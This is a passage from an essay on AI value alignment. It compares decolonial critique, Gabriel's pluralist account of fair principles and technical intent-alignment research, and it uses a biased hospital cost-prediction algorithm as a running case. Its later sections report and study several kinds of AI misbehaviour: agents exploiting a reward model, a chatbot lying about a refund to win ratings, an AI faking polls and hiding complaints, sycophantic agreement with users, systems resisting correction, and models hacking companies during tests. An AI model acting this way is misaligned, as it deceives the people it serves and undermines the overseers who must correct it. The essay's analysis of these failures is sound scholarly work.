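An engineer would call this a badly chosen proxy. The developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs but designed the algorithm to find those with the highest future costs. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) told US senators that no health dataset contains a variable called "future health needs", so the developers predicted a variable that was in the data. The remedy is to predict something else. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models, changing only the target,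 and looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3 per cent.

| What the model predicts | Black share of the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

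Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, and the new model was only somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on its own 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Using a target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The doctors who made the final decisions had corrected much less. Their intake was 19.2 per cent Black, compared with 18.3 per cent if patients had been picked at random among those with similar scores.

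### Why cost, and why less of it?

A decolonial critic would also ask why the designers chose cost, and why the health system spent less on these patients. To explain the choice of cost, Mohamed and colleagues point to the buyers, large health systems that wanted software to reduce spending and offer value for money, and gave less weight to inequality in care. Obermeyer and colleagues lend this some support, noting that the programmes exist partly to save money and that the Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs. For a finance department that wanted to know which patients would be expensive, the ideal and revealed specifications matched. It therefore matters who writes the ideal specification, because the algorithm was already aligned with one of the parties it served.

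In *Assessing risk, automating racism*, a commentary published alongside the study, Benjamin points to segregated hospitals, racist medical teaching and unequal insurance as reasons for the lower spending on Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues had suggested several causes, including poverty, doctors' perceptions of Black patients, and those patients' lower trust in medicine, which some studies trace to the Tuskegee syphilis experiment. Benjamin objects to the last explanation because she thinks the problem is that medical institutions have not been trustworthy. A hospital that blames mistrust may run an information campaign, while one that accepts Benjamin's view has to change how its staff treat people.

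A new target would have brought more sick Black patients into the programme fairly quickly, without first having to correct the historical inequalities in American medicine. But it would not have closed the $1,801 gap or made up for the care these patients had already missed. Even a count of chronic illnesses depends partly on access to care, since a hospital can count only the illnesses that doctors have diagnosed. Equal care would have dealt with the cause, and Benjamin suggests that the original tool might then have worked similarly for everyone. But achieving equal care would have taken much longer, and patients would have kept missing out in the meantime.

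Obermeyer and colleagues note that researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients with the same needs. Anyone who knew this had a reason to test cost as a proxy before selling the software. The case therefore supports the paper's claim that hindsight can provide foresight. It gives less support to the theory of coloniality, because the relevant history is that of American racism, and Mohamed and colleagues discuss the algorithm before they introduce any colonial theory.

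Some technical researchers accept much of the structural argument. In a 2020 article, the computer scientist Matt Kusner and his co-author Joshua Loftus recommend modelling the causes behind the data, such as how ethnicity affects access to care and how access affects cost. They want developers to work with the people an algorithm will affect, and they warn that an algorithmic fix sometimes hides the need for fundamental change in a system. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the article in the university course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

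In 2024, after a fix had been found, Obermeyer testified that many of the biased algorithms were still in use. He urged public health programmes to use their power as buyers, and said that developers should not be able to market an algorithm that predicts costs as one that predicts needs. These proposals address the incentives that Mohamed and colleagues had identified, which an engineer working only on the model could not change.

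### Critical technical practice

The first of the three tactics comes from Philip Agre, who took his doctorate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and later became a social scientist. Agre (1997) describes his attempt to reform AI from the inside. Researchers at the time generally assumed that people act by making a plan and then carrying it out. Agre filled notebooks with detailed accounts of washing dishes and taking out the rubbish, and came to believe that everyday activity consists mostly of responding to familiar surroundings. His colleagues told him to prove it by writing a program that solved problems better than theirs. He thought this test was unfair. His colleagues defined "planning" narrowly in their programs but in conversation could use the word for any orderly behaviour, so they could always say that his program was planning too.

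Agre and a fellow student, David Chapman, produced programs, including Pengi, which played a video game by improvising. But Pengi had an overhead view of its world, as conventional programs did, and had difficulty keeping track of the objects that mattered. Agre concluded that some technical difficulties come from mistaken ideas that a field no longer notices. In his view, a researcher who gets stuck should look for the idea responsible, revise it and build again, expecting to get stuck on a more instructive problem. This requires people who can both build systems and criticise the assumptions behind them, and who stay in the field instead of trying to replace it. Masís (2014), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, considers this push towards self-examination a more lasting contribution than any alternative kind of AI Agre offered.

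Mohamed and colleagues add questions about power to Agre's method, and want researchers to ask them throughout the technical work rather than leave them to a separate impact assessment. In the hospital case, "risk" meant expected spending in the model's training data, but a doctor could easily take it to mean danger to the patient. A team following this tactic would list everything it measures next to the thing each measurement stands for, and ask who might get a low number for some other reason. A team training a language model would write "answers our raters prefer" next to "good answers" and ask the same question while it could still change the target. The tactic has failed if the team fills in the list for every project but never changes a design.

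Agre's method might not have caught the hospital algorithm's failure, because he starts from a technical difficulty and the designers didn't have one. Their model predicted costs accurately. The patients it passed over had good reason to object, but many patients did not know that such software existed, so a team that wants to hear about failures of this kind has to ask the people affected.

### Reverse tutelage

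In reverse tutelage, the centre learns from the periphery. Mohamed and colleagues take the idea from historians who show that colonised people changed opinion in the imperial centres through revolt, activism and organisation. They connect it with the view that knowledge is always partial, whereas some AI researchers believe that enough data will give them a complete picture of the world. They also argue that AI researchers exercise power when they decide what goes into a dataset.

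The paper suggests learning through dialogue, documentation and design. Dialogue means conversation between cultures, in which researchers consider whether the ethics they call universal is only the dominant one. Documentation includes data sheets, which summarise what a dataset does and does not contain, and model cards, which do something similar for a trained system. The paper's example is a system that scores how toxic text is. Affected users exposed its limitations, and its developers documented improvements in later releases. For design, the paper cites citizens' juries and projects in which residents help to develop ways of holding algorithms to account.

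Before deciding what to predict, a team building the hospital tool would ask patients and clinic nurses why sick people don't come in. It would label every score as a prediction of spending, not need, and let patients help choose the target. The meetings have failed if developers spend them explaining the software. One way to check is to ask team members what the meetings changed their minds about.

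Documentation is probably the easiest of these for a company to adopt, and it changes the least by itself. A hospital that wants to save money could read an accurate description of a cost predictor and buy the predictor anyway. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that all of these proposals have limitations, and that a critical viewpoint may not have motivated their developers.

### Political community in place of benevolence

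As their third tactic, Mohamed and colleagues ask technologists to replace benevolence, in which experts decide what would help other people, with solidarity. They want communities to shape how they use AI, to own some of it, and to have ways to contest and reverse its effects on them. They recommend supporting grassroots groups such as Data for Black Lives, Black in AI and the Deep Learning Indaba. They also draw on anticolonial writing about friendship and on philosophies such as Ubuntu, an African ethic that stresses people's dependence on one another.

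The demand for ways to contest and reverse a system is easier to turn into an instruction than friendship is. Before launching the hospital tool, the team would agree with a patients' organisation on which results would make the team withdraw the tool. It would also let individual patients challenge their scores and pay for the organisation to get its own technical advice. The tactic has failed if patients can complain but can't stop anything. The authority to make such promises often belongs to the company's managers or the hospital rather than the research team, so the tactic depends most on people who may never read a paper about AI research.

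### When communities disagree

The tactics don't include a procedure for settling conflicts between the communities a team listens to. Suppose one patients' group wants the hospital to predict avoidable emergencies, because its members live far from a clinic and tend to arrive already in danger. Another wants it to predict chronic illness, because its members need steady care for several conditions. Both targets are defensible, but they select different people, and the programme has limited places. The team could question its assumptions, learn from both groups and stand in solidarity with both, and still not know which model to train.

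Mohamed and colleagues accept that tactics do not lead to "a conclusive solution or method". They see tactics as a way for people to develop other accounts of AI together, and they leave the outcome open. One defence of this is that every procedure favours somebody. A majority vote among the patients in the hospital study, for instance, would have given Black patients about an eighth of the votes on a tool that was failing them in particular. And a team that has never heard from the two groups can't settle their conflict fairly, because it doesn't know that they disagree.

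But the hospital has to choose a target to train its model on. If the groups have not agreed on how to decide, the hospital or the software company will decide for them, as it would have done without the tactics. Listening to more people can improve that decision, but the same institution keeps the power to make it. Mohamed and colleagues want to shift that power, so they need a rule for choosing between the two targets. Even the losing group would have to be able to accept that rule as fair, and their paper does not offer one.

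## The pluralist case for fair principles

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asks how anyone can choose values for AI when people hold competing moral views, without some people imposing theirs on everyone else. A patients' group that loses an argument over a hospital's software, for example, has no reason to accept the result merely because somebody else is sure it is right. Gabriel argues that researchers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair, rather than try to discover the true moral theory and build it into machines.

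### Why a true theory would not be enough

Gabriel argues that designers can't avoid the choice by having a system learn values from people's behaviour, because somebody would still have to decide whose behaviour to include and whether to leave out people who are plainly unethical or unreasonable. People can also be mistaken, so their behaviour can't settle what a machine ought to do. And their wishes may reflect past injustice. Gabriel borrows the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may come to want less. A system that gave everyone what they seemed to want would then do the least for these people.

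Asking people for their moral opinions has a similar drawback. Gabriel and Ghazavi discuss the Moral Machine experiment, which collected the intuitions of millions of people about whom a driverless car should spare when it can't spare everyone. Most preferred to save more lives. But participants in poorer countries tended to give more weight to the lives of people with high status. Gabriel and Ghazavi observe that many people hold this view, although it is hard to defend.

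Designers have to make moral judgements, but even true ones may be impossible to justify to everyone they affect. Suppose a company discovers that utilitarianism is true, meaning that the right act is always the one that produces the most happiness, and builds the theory into a system that advises hospitals on when to end life support. One patient's family belongs to a religion that forbids ending life early. None of the company's arguments would convince them, and they aren't being stupid or dishonest in rejecting those arguments. As far as they can tell, the decision about their father's death is based on a stranger's opinion.

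Gabriel relies here on the American political philosopher John Rawls, who held that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about how to live even when they think carefully and in good faith. This claim, known as reasonable pluralism, allows that there may be a moral truth but implies that nobody can count on showing it to everyone. A company that encodes a single theory therefore imposes it on people who don't share it, and Gabriel warns that with a powerful technology this could become domination. People are free to ignore a philosopher's book defending an unpopular theory, but they can't ignore a system that allocates medical care or decides who may cross a border.

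Some philosophers propose dealing with moral doubt by dividing their confidence among several moral theories and choosing the option that does best overall. Gabriel thinks this may help an individual decide. But other people will divide their confidence differently, with equally good reason, and the method gives them no grounds for accepting someone else's result.

Someone who believes in a single true moral theory can object that this sacrifices too much. If most people in a country approve of oppressing a minority, a machine that waits for agreement will leave the minority oppressed. Gabriel accepts that designers may have to build in limits on oppressive practices, even popular ones. He can accept this because he starts from the conviction that people are free and equal, rather than from whatever people agree on. This still imposes that conviction on anyone who believes in a natural hierarchy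 of castes or races. The best defence is that it imposes less than a whole moral theory would, and that it protects the people most likely to be harmed by others' moral certainty.

The word "reasonable" can also be abused, since somebody has to judge which disagreements deserve respect. Colonial administrators often justified their rule by denying that the people under it could reason for themselves. Gabriel's argument does not justify this, but a developer could use the same language to dismiss inconvenient objections as unreasonable.

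### Consensus, the veil of ignorance and voting

Gabriel considers three ways to find fair principles. One is an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different reasons. In the life support case, the family and a utilitarian doctor will never agree about the value of life. They might still agree that the system should explain the options and leave the decision to relatives. The family would accept this because it protects their faith, and the doctor would accept it because relatives usually know best what the patient would have wanted. The agreement covers only what the system may do, so neither has to give up a belief.

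A country's own principles of justice can sometimes serve this purpose. Americans have already appealed to theirs when criticising algorithms that recommend parole. But Gabriel thinks domestic principles are not enough, because some governments oppress people and decent societies disagree about what is right. AI may also be hard to divide along borders. He compares it to the internet, where the original design choices still matter even though many governments have tried to control it locally. He therefore looks for a global consensus, and his leading candidate is human rights. In a summary of his argument, DeepMind (2020) noted that people have found support for these rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions, though how much agreement this shows is disputed.

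The second way is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. In the hospital case, a chooser would not know whether she was Black or white, how far she lived from a clinic, or how many illnesses she had, so she could not favour her own group. Gabriel thinks that people behind the veil would probably want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. He is less sure about human control, but thinks they might insist on opportunities for it, since they would know that they had lives of their own to lead.

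The third way draws on social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual views into a collective decision. It has the advantage of not requiring people to agree, but combining their views can go wrong even when everyone is sincere. Suppose three equally large groups of patients rank three things the hospital could predict: emergencies, chronic illness and pain.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
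|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Emergencies | Chronic illness | Pain |
| Group B | Chronic illness | Pain | Emergencies |
| Group C | Pain | Emergencies | Chronic illness |

Groups A and C prefer emergencies to chronic illness, A and B prefer chronic illness to pain, and B and C prefer pain to emergencies. Whatever the hospital picks, two-thirds of its patients would prefer something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. Kenneth Arrow later proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of seemingly mild conditions. Gabriel sees this as a serious obstacle to a machine that continuously adds up everyone's preferences. He distinguishes such a machine from a democratic approach, in which people settle the main principles through discussion and voting and leave the system to work out the details.

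None of the three would determine exactly what the hospital should do. The veil comes closest, because it directs attention to the patients who would be worst off under each choice. But the hospital would still have to decide whether living with five illnesses is worse than facing a sudden emergency far from help.

### Benefit to the world's worst-off

Behind the veil of ignorance, nobody knows whether they will be rich or poor. Gabriel suggests that people in this position might oppose a large gap between those who gain from AI and those who lose from it. They might even require AI to bring the greatest benefit to whoever has least. If that principle applied globally, AI would have to benefit the world's worst-off people to count as value-aligned.

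Gabriel's condition demands much more than doing what the designers intended. Suppose a company could build either of two diagnostic systems. One would add ten months of healthy life for the average person in a rich country and nothing for the average person in a poor one. The other would add four months in the rich country and three in the poor one. If the two countries have equal populations, the first system does more good in total, since it adds ten months for every pair of people and the second adds seven. Both might work exactly as intended, but only the second could meet the condition, because the first does nothing for the people who have least. The condition makes the distribution of benefits part of alignment, rather than something for governments to sort out afterwards.

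Gabriel proposes this tentatively, as a strong version of what people might choose. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence of what they do choose. In its experiments, which had 2,508 participants, people behind a veil of ignorance picked principles favouring the worst-off more often than people who knew their position.

Gabriel later defended a similar standard more firmly, but for a narrower group. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he argues that norms of equality apply to AI in certain social settings. Systems used there must support citizens' rights and produce fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off members of society. The 2020 condition covered the whole world, so it includes a woman in Kenya who labels data for a system used only in the United States. But she is not a citizen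 or a member of the society where the system operates. A decolonial critic would say that a theory of justice for AI should cover cases like hers.

Even the global condition concerns what people receive from AI, not who controls it. A generous company could satisfy it by giving a free medical system to the poorest people in the world without consulting them. Mohamed and colleagues would call this benevolence and want solidarity instead, with communities able to contest the system and own part of it. Gabriel can reply that people behind the veil might value human control for the sake of their own freedom, but he doesn't make such control a condition of alignment, as benefit to the worst-off would be.

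### The exchange between the two papers

DeepMind published its summary of Gabriel's draft on 13 January 2020, three days before Mohamed and colleagues submitted "Decolonial AI" to a journal. "Decolonial AI" cites Gabriel on the question of whose values an AI system represents. An early draft of Gabriel's paper cites Paola Ricaurte's work on data and coloniality but not "Decolonial AI". Gabriel added "Decolonial AI" while revising, and the version that appeared in October cites it in two notes.

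Gabriel lists several sets of values that AI might follow, including an ethic of mutual recognition that puts human relationships first. A note compares this ethic with Ubuntu and its idea that "a person is a person through other persons". Mohamed and colleagues use Ubuntu to help describe how technologists and communities might live and work together, while Gabriel treats it as something a designer might put into the specification. A company could follow his suggestion by training a chatbot to value relationships, without changing the company's own relationship with anybody.

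The other note uses "Decolonial AI" to show that domination already occurs in AI. This strengthens Gabriel's argument, which might otherwise seem to be about machines that nobody has built. But the domination in the decolonial paper has a different source. Gabriel fears that people who are sure of a moral theory will build it into everyone's technology. Palantir tested predictive policing in New Orleans without public approval. The company had a product that the police wanted to use, and neither needed a moral theory to run the trial. The trial might well violate principles that everyone could accept, but those principles alone would not have given the city's residents a way to stop it.

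The acknowledgements show that the authors also knew one another's thinking first-hand. Gabriel thanks Isaac, Png, Weidinger and Vafa Ghazavi. Mohamed and colleagues thank Gabriel and Weidinger, and name Ghazavi among the people who influenced their thinking.

Ghazavi and Gabriel then wrote *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, which cites the hospital algorithm and predictive policing as cases of "social value misalignment", in which a system is unfair or fails to do what a society wants from it. Their remedy is social value alignment. They worry that the people writing ethical guidelines for AI do not represent everyone the technology affects, and they support this by quoting Mohamed's complaint about unquestioned values from the 2018 essay.

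Gabriel and Ghazavi conclude that people have a right to contribute to discussions about technologies that profoundly affect them, and that principles that ignore this right lack legitimacy. They also conclude that the discussion will produce better principles because, as John Stuart Mill argued, each person sees only part of the truth. This gives Mohamed's concern about representation a firmer basis than an appeal for diversity, which can sound like a request for a favour, because it makes inclusion a condition that the principles have to meet.

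Gabriel and Ghazavi leave out most of Mohamed's explanation for the problem. Their chapter never mentions colonialism, except in the title of his essay in the bibliography, and it doesn't cite his 2020 paper with Png and Isaac. It does use historical cases to show that technology carries values, such as the Atlanta highway that planners routed to separate white neighbourhoods from Black ones. Mohamed, Png and Isaac instead use history to explain why the same groups keep bearing the harm and why others are in a position to decide.

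The proposed remedies depend on the diagnosis of the problem. A more inclusive discussion would bring in missing voices, but it could still leave a few companies owning the systems and the data. Gabriel and Ghazavi don't deny this, and a right to influence a technology means more than a right to be heard. But they don't say who would have to give up power for people to have that influence.

### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

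*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which Gabriel co-wrote, considers assistants that act for one person in dealings with many others. It treats alignment as a matter of balancing the preferences, goals and needs of several parties. Rules could settle how much each party may claim, and the paper argues that these rules should probably come from a fair process of social deliberation and have people's active endorsement. They may vary with local customs, and governments are best placed to turn them into law.

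Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, build a general account of alignment on this idea. They reject two popular targets, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", arguing that both are incomplete and rest on the wrong kind of justification. Suppose a landlord uses an AI assistant to choose between applicants for a flat. If the assistant followed the landlord's intentions, it would rank them however the landlord liked. Telling it to be helpful, honest and harmless wouldn't settle much either, because any ranking helps the landlord and disappoints somebody, so the designers would still have to work out which disappointments are unfair.

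Gabriel and Keeling think the deeper fault is that neither target accounts adequately for the need to justify a system's operation to the people it affects. The landlord's wishes may explain to a rejected applicant why the assistant turned her down, but they don't give her a reason to accept the decision. In a society where people hold different moral beliefs, the justification has to be one they can share. Alignment should therefore aim for whatever principles a fair process produces. Gabriel and Keeling argue that these principles can be complete enough to guide a system while allowing for differences of context, and that they reveal kinds of misalignment that other accounts miss.

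Some critics think this stretches the word "misalignment" too far. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites Gabriel and Keeling for a broad sense of misalignment that includes harmful effects on society. It argues that harm alone cannot prove a system misaligned, because researchers need to set the target before they look at the results. It also asks how long they should wait for the consequences. A fair process can supply the target, since people could agree in advance that an assistant must not reject applicants because of their race. A harm would then count as misalignment only if it violated such a principle. Deciding how long to wait is harder, especially for the harms that concern decolonial critics, which may take a generation to appear.

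Mohamed and colleagues asked who has the power to write the ideal specification, and Gabriel and Keeling answer that nobody may write it alone. Their account clearly improves on a rule that serves whoever operates the system. If a developer owes a justification to everyone the system affects, the rejected applicant has a claim even though she isn't the customer. The developer can't meet that claim by pointing to its good intentions or to a list of values its staff wrote.

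But this is a standard for judging how people use power, and somebody still has to control the process and act on its results. If the developer does, it will have reasons to prefer some results. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes the complaint that financial incentives often turn alignment research into "product development in disguise", and the same incentives could shape which questions a company puts to the public. Gabriel has long accepted that alignment involves politics. Asked in the Future of Life Institute's *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* why he divided the subject into technical and normative parts without a political one, he pointed to the challenge of reconciling people's views fairly. That task is political, but it differs from deciding who owns a system or who can shut it down.

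A pluralist can reasonably reply that decolonial critics need a theory of fair principles too. Anyone who wants companies to cede power must decide who should receive it, and handing it to a national government or the loudest community group could create a new form of domination. A fair process would give them a way to judge such proposals. But to get the decision changed, the rejected applicant needs both a sound argument that the assistant treated her unfairly and a court, regulator or tenants' union that the company has to obey.

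## The technical case for following intentions first

Suppose the rejected applicant wins her case, and a tribunal orders the company behind the landlord's assistant to make it rank people only by their income and their record as tenants. The company still has to get the assistant to do that. If training teaches it to satisfy the tribunal's inspectors while still ranking applicants much as before, the ruling has not helped her. Technical safety researchers argue that a system can't serve anybody's values unless it reliably follows somebody's intentions, so reliability comes first and people can choose the values afterwards.

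### Trying to do what somebody wants

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, an essay that DeepMind researchers later drew on, Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Researchers call this property intent alignment. Christiano compares such a system to a human assistant who works as hard as she can for her employer. If she buys him apples because she thinks he likes them, when he prefers oranges, she has misjudged his taste but is still aligned with him. Learning more about him would make her better at her job without making her more aligned.

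Christiano's definition of alignment covers getting an AI to try to do the right thing, but not working out which thing is right. He accepts that a broader definition would be defensible, but prefers the narrow one because the broad one includes many problems that he considers less urgent and that probably need different techniques. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, he described the stereotypical bad case as a system that wants the world to contain a lot of paperclips, when humanity wants to flourish.

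An assistant who buys the wrong fruit will be glad when her employer corrects her. An AI system whose goal differs from its operator's may have a reason to resist correction or hide what it is doing, whoever the operator is. A Catholic hospital and a utilitarian charity disagree about a great deal, but neither could use such a system. This is the best argument for working on intentions first, since it doesn't depend on anyone's moral views.

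The definition is hard to apply, though. Christiano admits that it is extremely imprecise, and that "what the operator wants" is even harder to pin down than "trying". In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton and colleagues add that nobody knows how to express an AI's intent mathematically. Researchers can't just ask a system what it is trying to do, because they wouldn't know whether to trust the answer.

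### Learning the goal from feedback

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way for DeepMind to make progress without defining intent. A reward model learns what the user wants, and the agent works out how to achieve it. The plan assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it.

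Some results are too long or too technical for a person to judge alone. Leike and colleagues give the example of training an agent to write a fantasy novel, where the user would have to read a whole book to give one piece of feedback. So the user first trains simpler agents to summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess how the characters develop, and uses them to help judge the novels. The user could repeat this process, with each generation of agents helping to train the next on a harder task. Leike and colleagues don't know whether small errors in the early agents would grow into large ones later.

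They also reproduce a result from Atari games that shows how the basic method can fail. Researchers trained a reward model, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its real score in the game fell sharply, because it had learned to exploit errors in the model. The researchers could detect this because the game has its own score. A hospital has no such score for good care, so a similar failure there could go unnoticed for much longer. Leike and colleagues call this problem possibly the greatest weakness of their approach.

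Their plan deals with one agent and one user. They set aside what they call the "preference payload", which includes whose preferences an agent should follow, how to combine different people's preferences, and when the agent should disobey. They say these questions are obviously important, but claim that their method does not depend on any particular ethics, user preferences, or legal or social framework, as long as people can supply enough feedback.

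### Systems that only talk

Kenton and colleagues argue that a system that can only produce text can still do serious harm, because language is a very good medium for deceiving and manipulating people. Most early work on alignment imagined agents that act in the physical world, such as cleaning robots, and text-only systems seemed to have few ways of doing such harm. Kenton and colleagues also examine offensive content and the exploitation of loopholes in an objective.

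Researchers can check whether a system meets their definition of deception without knowing what it intends. Suppose a company trains a customer service chatbot to earn high ratings. The chatbot tells a customer that her refund is on its way, and she gives it five stars. If there is no refund, the chatbot has deceived her, because she responded as if something false were true and her rating benefited the chatbot by the measure used in training. The definition also covers white lies and withheld information.

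Kenton and colleagues leave out malicious use and other harms, including job losses and the danger that people will trust a system too much because it talks like a person. They also set aside a possible conflict between removing bias from a model's language and enabling it to talk with people the way they talk themselves. This conflict is difficult to separate from their subject, because a designer who decides how a model should speak is writing part of its specification and can make a mistake there as easily as in any other part.

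### Which risks DeepMind took on in 2025

Kenton and Everitt, listed first on that paper, also contributed to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a much longer plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match skilled people across a wide range of tasks. The plan sorts the risks into four areas, mainly according to who, if anyone, has bad intentions.

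| Risk area | What happens | Example | Does the plan address it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure | Yes |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | It gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong | Yes |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | It overloads a power line that needed maintenance | No |
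| Structural risks | People, organisations and AI systems interact harmfully, with no single one at fault | AI gradually takes over political and economic responsibilities | No |

Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to prevent the severe ones. They leave out structural risks because each tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution that a developer can't create alone. They describe technical work as only half of what is needed and call governance "equally if not more important".

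They propose two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model with the right goals, using AI to help people judge its work. In case that fails, they also limit the model's access and monitor what it does, as a company might with an employee it doesn't trust. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed that their models had hacked real companies during tests, which is evidence that misalignment is a real concern. However, Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that an outside firm had apparently misconfigured Google's test.

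The plan uses "knowingly" broadly, to include a bias that a system cannot put into words, as long as the harm comes from the system or its training and not from circumstances it could not detect. A lending model that rejects minority applicants because of their race is therefore misaligned. This definition brings a standard case from AI ethics into technical safety, but only if the designers would not endorse the model's reason.

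In one of the plan's examples, an AI helping to design a new city decides that every neighbourhood should have the same layout. It knows that most people would dislike this but believes they would agree if they knew better, so it invents polls that show public support and hides the complaints. Shah and colleagues call this paternalism and count it as misalignment. Mohamed and colleagues also warned of paternalism, but by governments, charities and companies. If the developer wanted the identical neighbourhoods and told the AI to invent the polls, the residents would suffer the same harm, but it would not count as misalignment or misuse, because both require going against the developer's intent.

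The plan also covers only severe harm, defined as harm that significantly damages humanity. Any harm that happens regularly falls below this threshold. Shah and colleagues' example is a self-driving car crash, since human drivers have fatal crashes all the time. For most lesser risks, they recommend releasing a system in stages, watching for problems and fixing them. This is sensible engineering, but someone has to experience each problem before the developer can observe it. Mohamed and colleagues objected that companies choose people with little power for beta-testing. A developer following the plan would need a separate rule for deciding who is exposed to a new system first.

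### Can people load the values later?

Leike and colleagues claim to be agnostic about ethics. Their position is a version of what Gabriel calls the "simple thesis", the view that researchers can solve the technical problem in a way that lets people load whatever values they like afterwards. Some who hold this view also conclude that the philosophy can wait. Gabriel doubts the thesis because he thinks the way researchers build a system may affect which values it can hold.

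Gabriel's argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. Utilitarianism has the same structure, with happiness in place of reward. He therefore expects utilitarianism and similar theories to be easier to build into such agents than other kinds of theory. Some of those other theories require only that everybody have enough of certain goods, and having more doesn't matter. Under others, people have rights that nobody may violate to improve the total. Kantian theories require an agent to understand what a reason is and to test its reasons before acting.

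The problem is easiest to see with rights. Suppose a hospital's system earns one point for every healthy year it gives patients and loses 50 points each time it reveals someone's medical records without permission. If revealing one patient's records would give other patients 60 healthy years, the system gains ten points by revealing them. The designers could raise the penalty to 100 points, but the system would still gain from a disclosure worth 110 years. No fixed penalty guarantees the patient's right to privacy, because a large enough benefit to others can outweigh it.

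Leike and colleagues wrote a short proof that can be used against this argument, although it came two years earlier and had a different purpose. A history is the full sequence of an agent's actions and observations, and H is the set of all histories that count as good behaviour. Every few steps, the agent receives a reward of 1 if its history so far belongs to H, and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that collects as much of this reward as possible will keep its history in H, as long as some way of acting is sure to do so. If the designers exclude from H every history that contains an unauthorised disclosure, no number of healthy years can make a disclosure worthwhile. An agent can therefore maximise reward and still respect rights absolutely.

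But the proof shows only that a suitable reward exists. Leike and colleagues point out that a reward model may be unable to represent that reward, need too much data to learn it, or apply it wrongly in new situations. Gabriel claims that some theories are easier to build in than others, and the proof is compatible with that. The proof also covers only conduct, not motive. Kant contrasted a shopkeeper who gives honest change out of duty with one who does so because cheating is bad for business. Their histories could be identical, so a reward based on histories would score them equally.

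Developers now train language models in a way that weakens part of Gabriel's argument. They often write principles in ordinary language and ask people, or another model, which of two answers follows them better. These principles can describe rights and duties as easily as amounts of happiness. The models have also learned from a great deal of human writing about promises, privacy and fairness. Training still maximises a prediction of the judges' approval, but the judges needn't be utilitarians. Gabriel noted in 2020 that giving reasons seemed to require an advanced grasp of natural language, which few artificial agents had then but the best language models have now.

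The rest of the argument is stronger. A reward model still reduces each answer to a single number. If raters sometimes forgive a small breach of privacy in a very useful answer, the model will learn to make the same trade, and privacy will again be weighed against usefulness instead of protected as a right. Raters can also reward something other than the principle. Shah and colleagues describe an experiment in which users asked a model to comment on an argument and mentioned whether they liked it. The model's assessment matched the user's opinion 80 per cent of the time, possibly because raters had favoured answers that agreed with them. They also cite research from 2024 which found that training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly changes the first few words of its answers, so a principle learned that way may be shallow.

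Comparing answers in pairs introduces its own bias towards values that a rater can recognise in a single answer. A rater can spot rudeness that way, but usually not unfairness across ten thousand loan decisions, because each refusal may look reasonable on its own. A developer who wanted to build fairness between groups into such a system would have to change how it collects feedback. The simple thesis is therefore doubtful as a prediction, but Gabriel thinks it may still express a good aim, designing AI that is open to many different values. Kenton and colleagues, who include Gabriel, report his doubts and accept that technical methods may have to take them into account.

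### Aligned with whom?

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) objects that no system is simply aligned; it is always aligned to some degree with some principal (economists' term for someone who delegates a task to an agent) and may be badly misaligned with another. The cost-predicting hospital algorithm fits this description, since it served the finance department and failed many of the sickest patients.

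LaCroix locates misalignment along three axes: objectives (whether the measure given to a system captures the real goal), information (whether people can see and check what the system does), and principals (whose goals count). Progress on one does not guarantee progress on the others. For example, a company could write a perfect objective and publish every detail of how its system works, but the system could still serve the company at other people's expense.

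This leads LaCroix to reject the usual division of alignment into technical and normative parts. In his view, both concern objectives, because the normative part is about choosing the goal and the technical part is about building it in. Neither deals with a company that keeps its data secret, or with people who have no authority to contest a decision. He sorts principals into "shareholders", who create, deploy, use or profit from a system, and "stakeholders", whom it affects. The labels are awkward, because he counts regulators and ordinary users as shareholders alongside companies. But he is right that the worst conflicts are likely to arise when the people a system affects have no part in running it.

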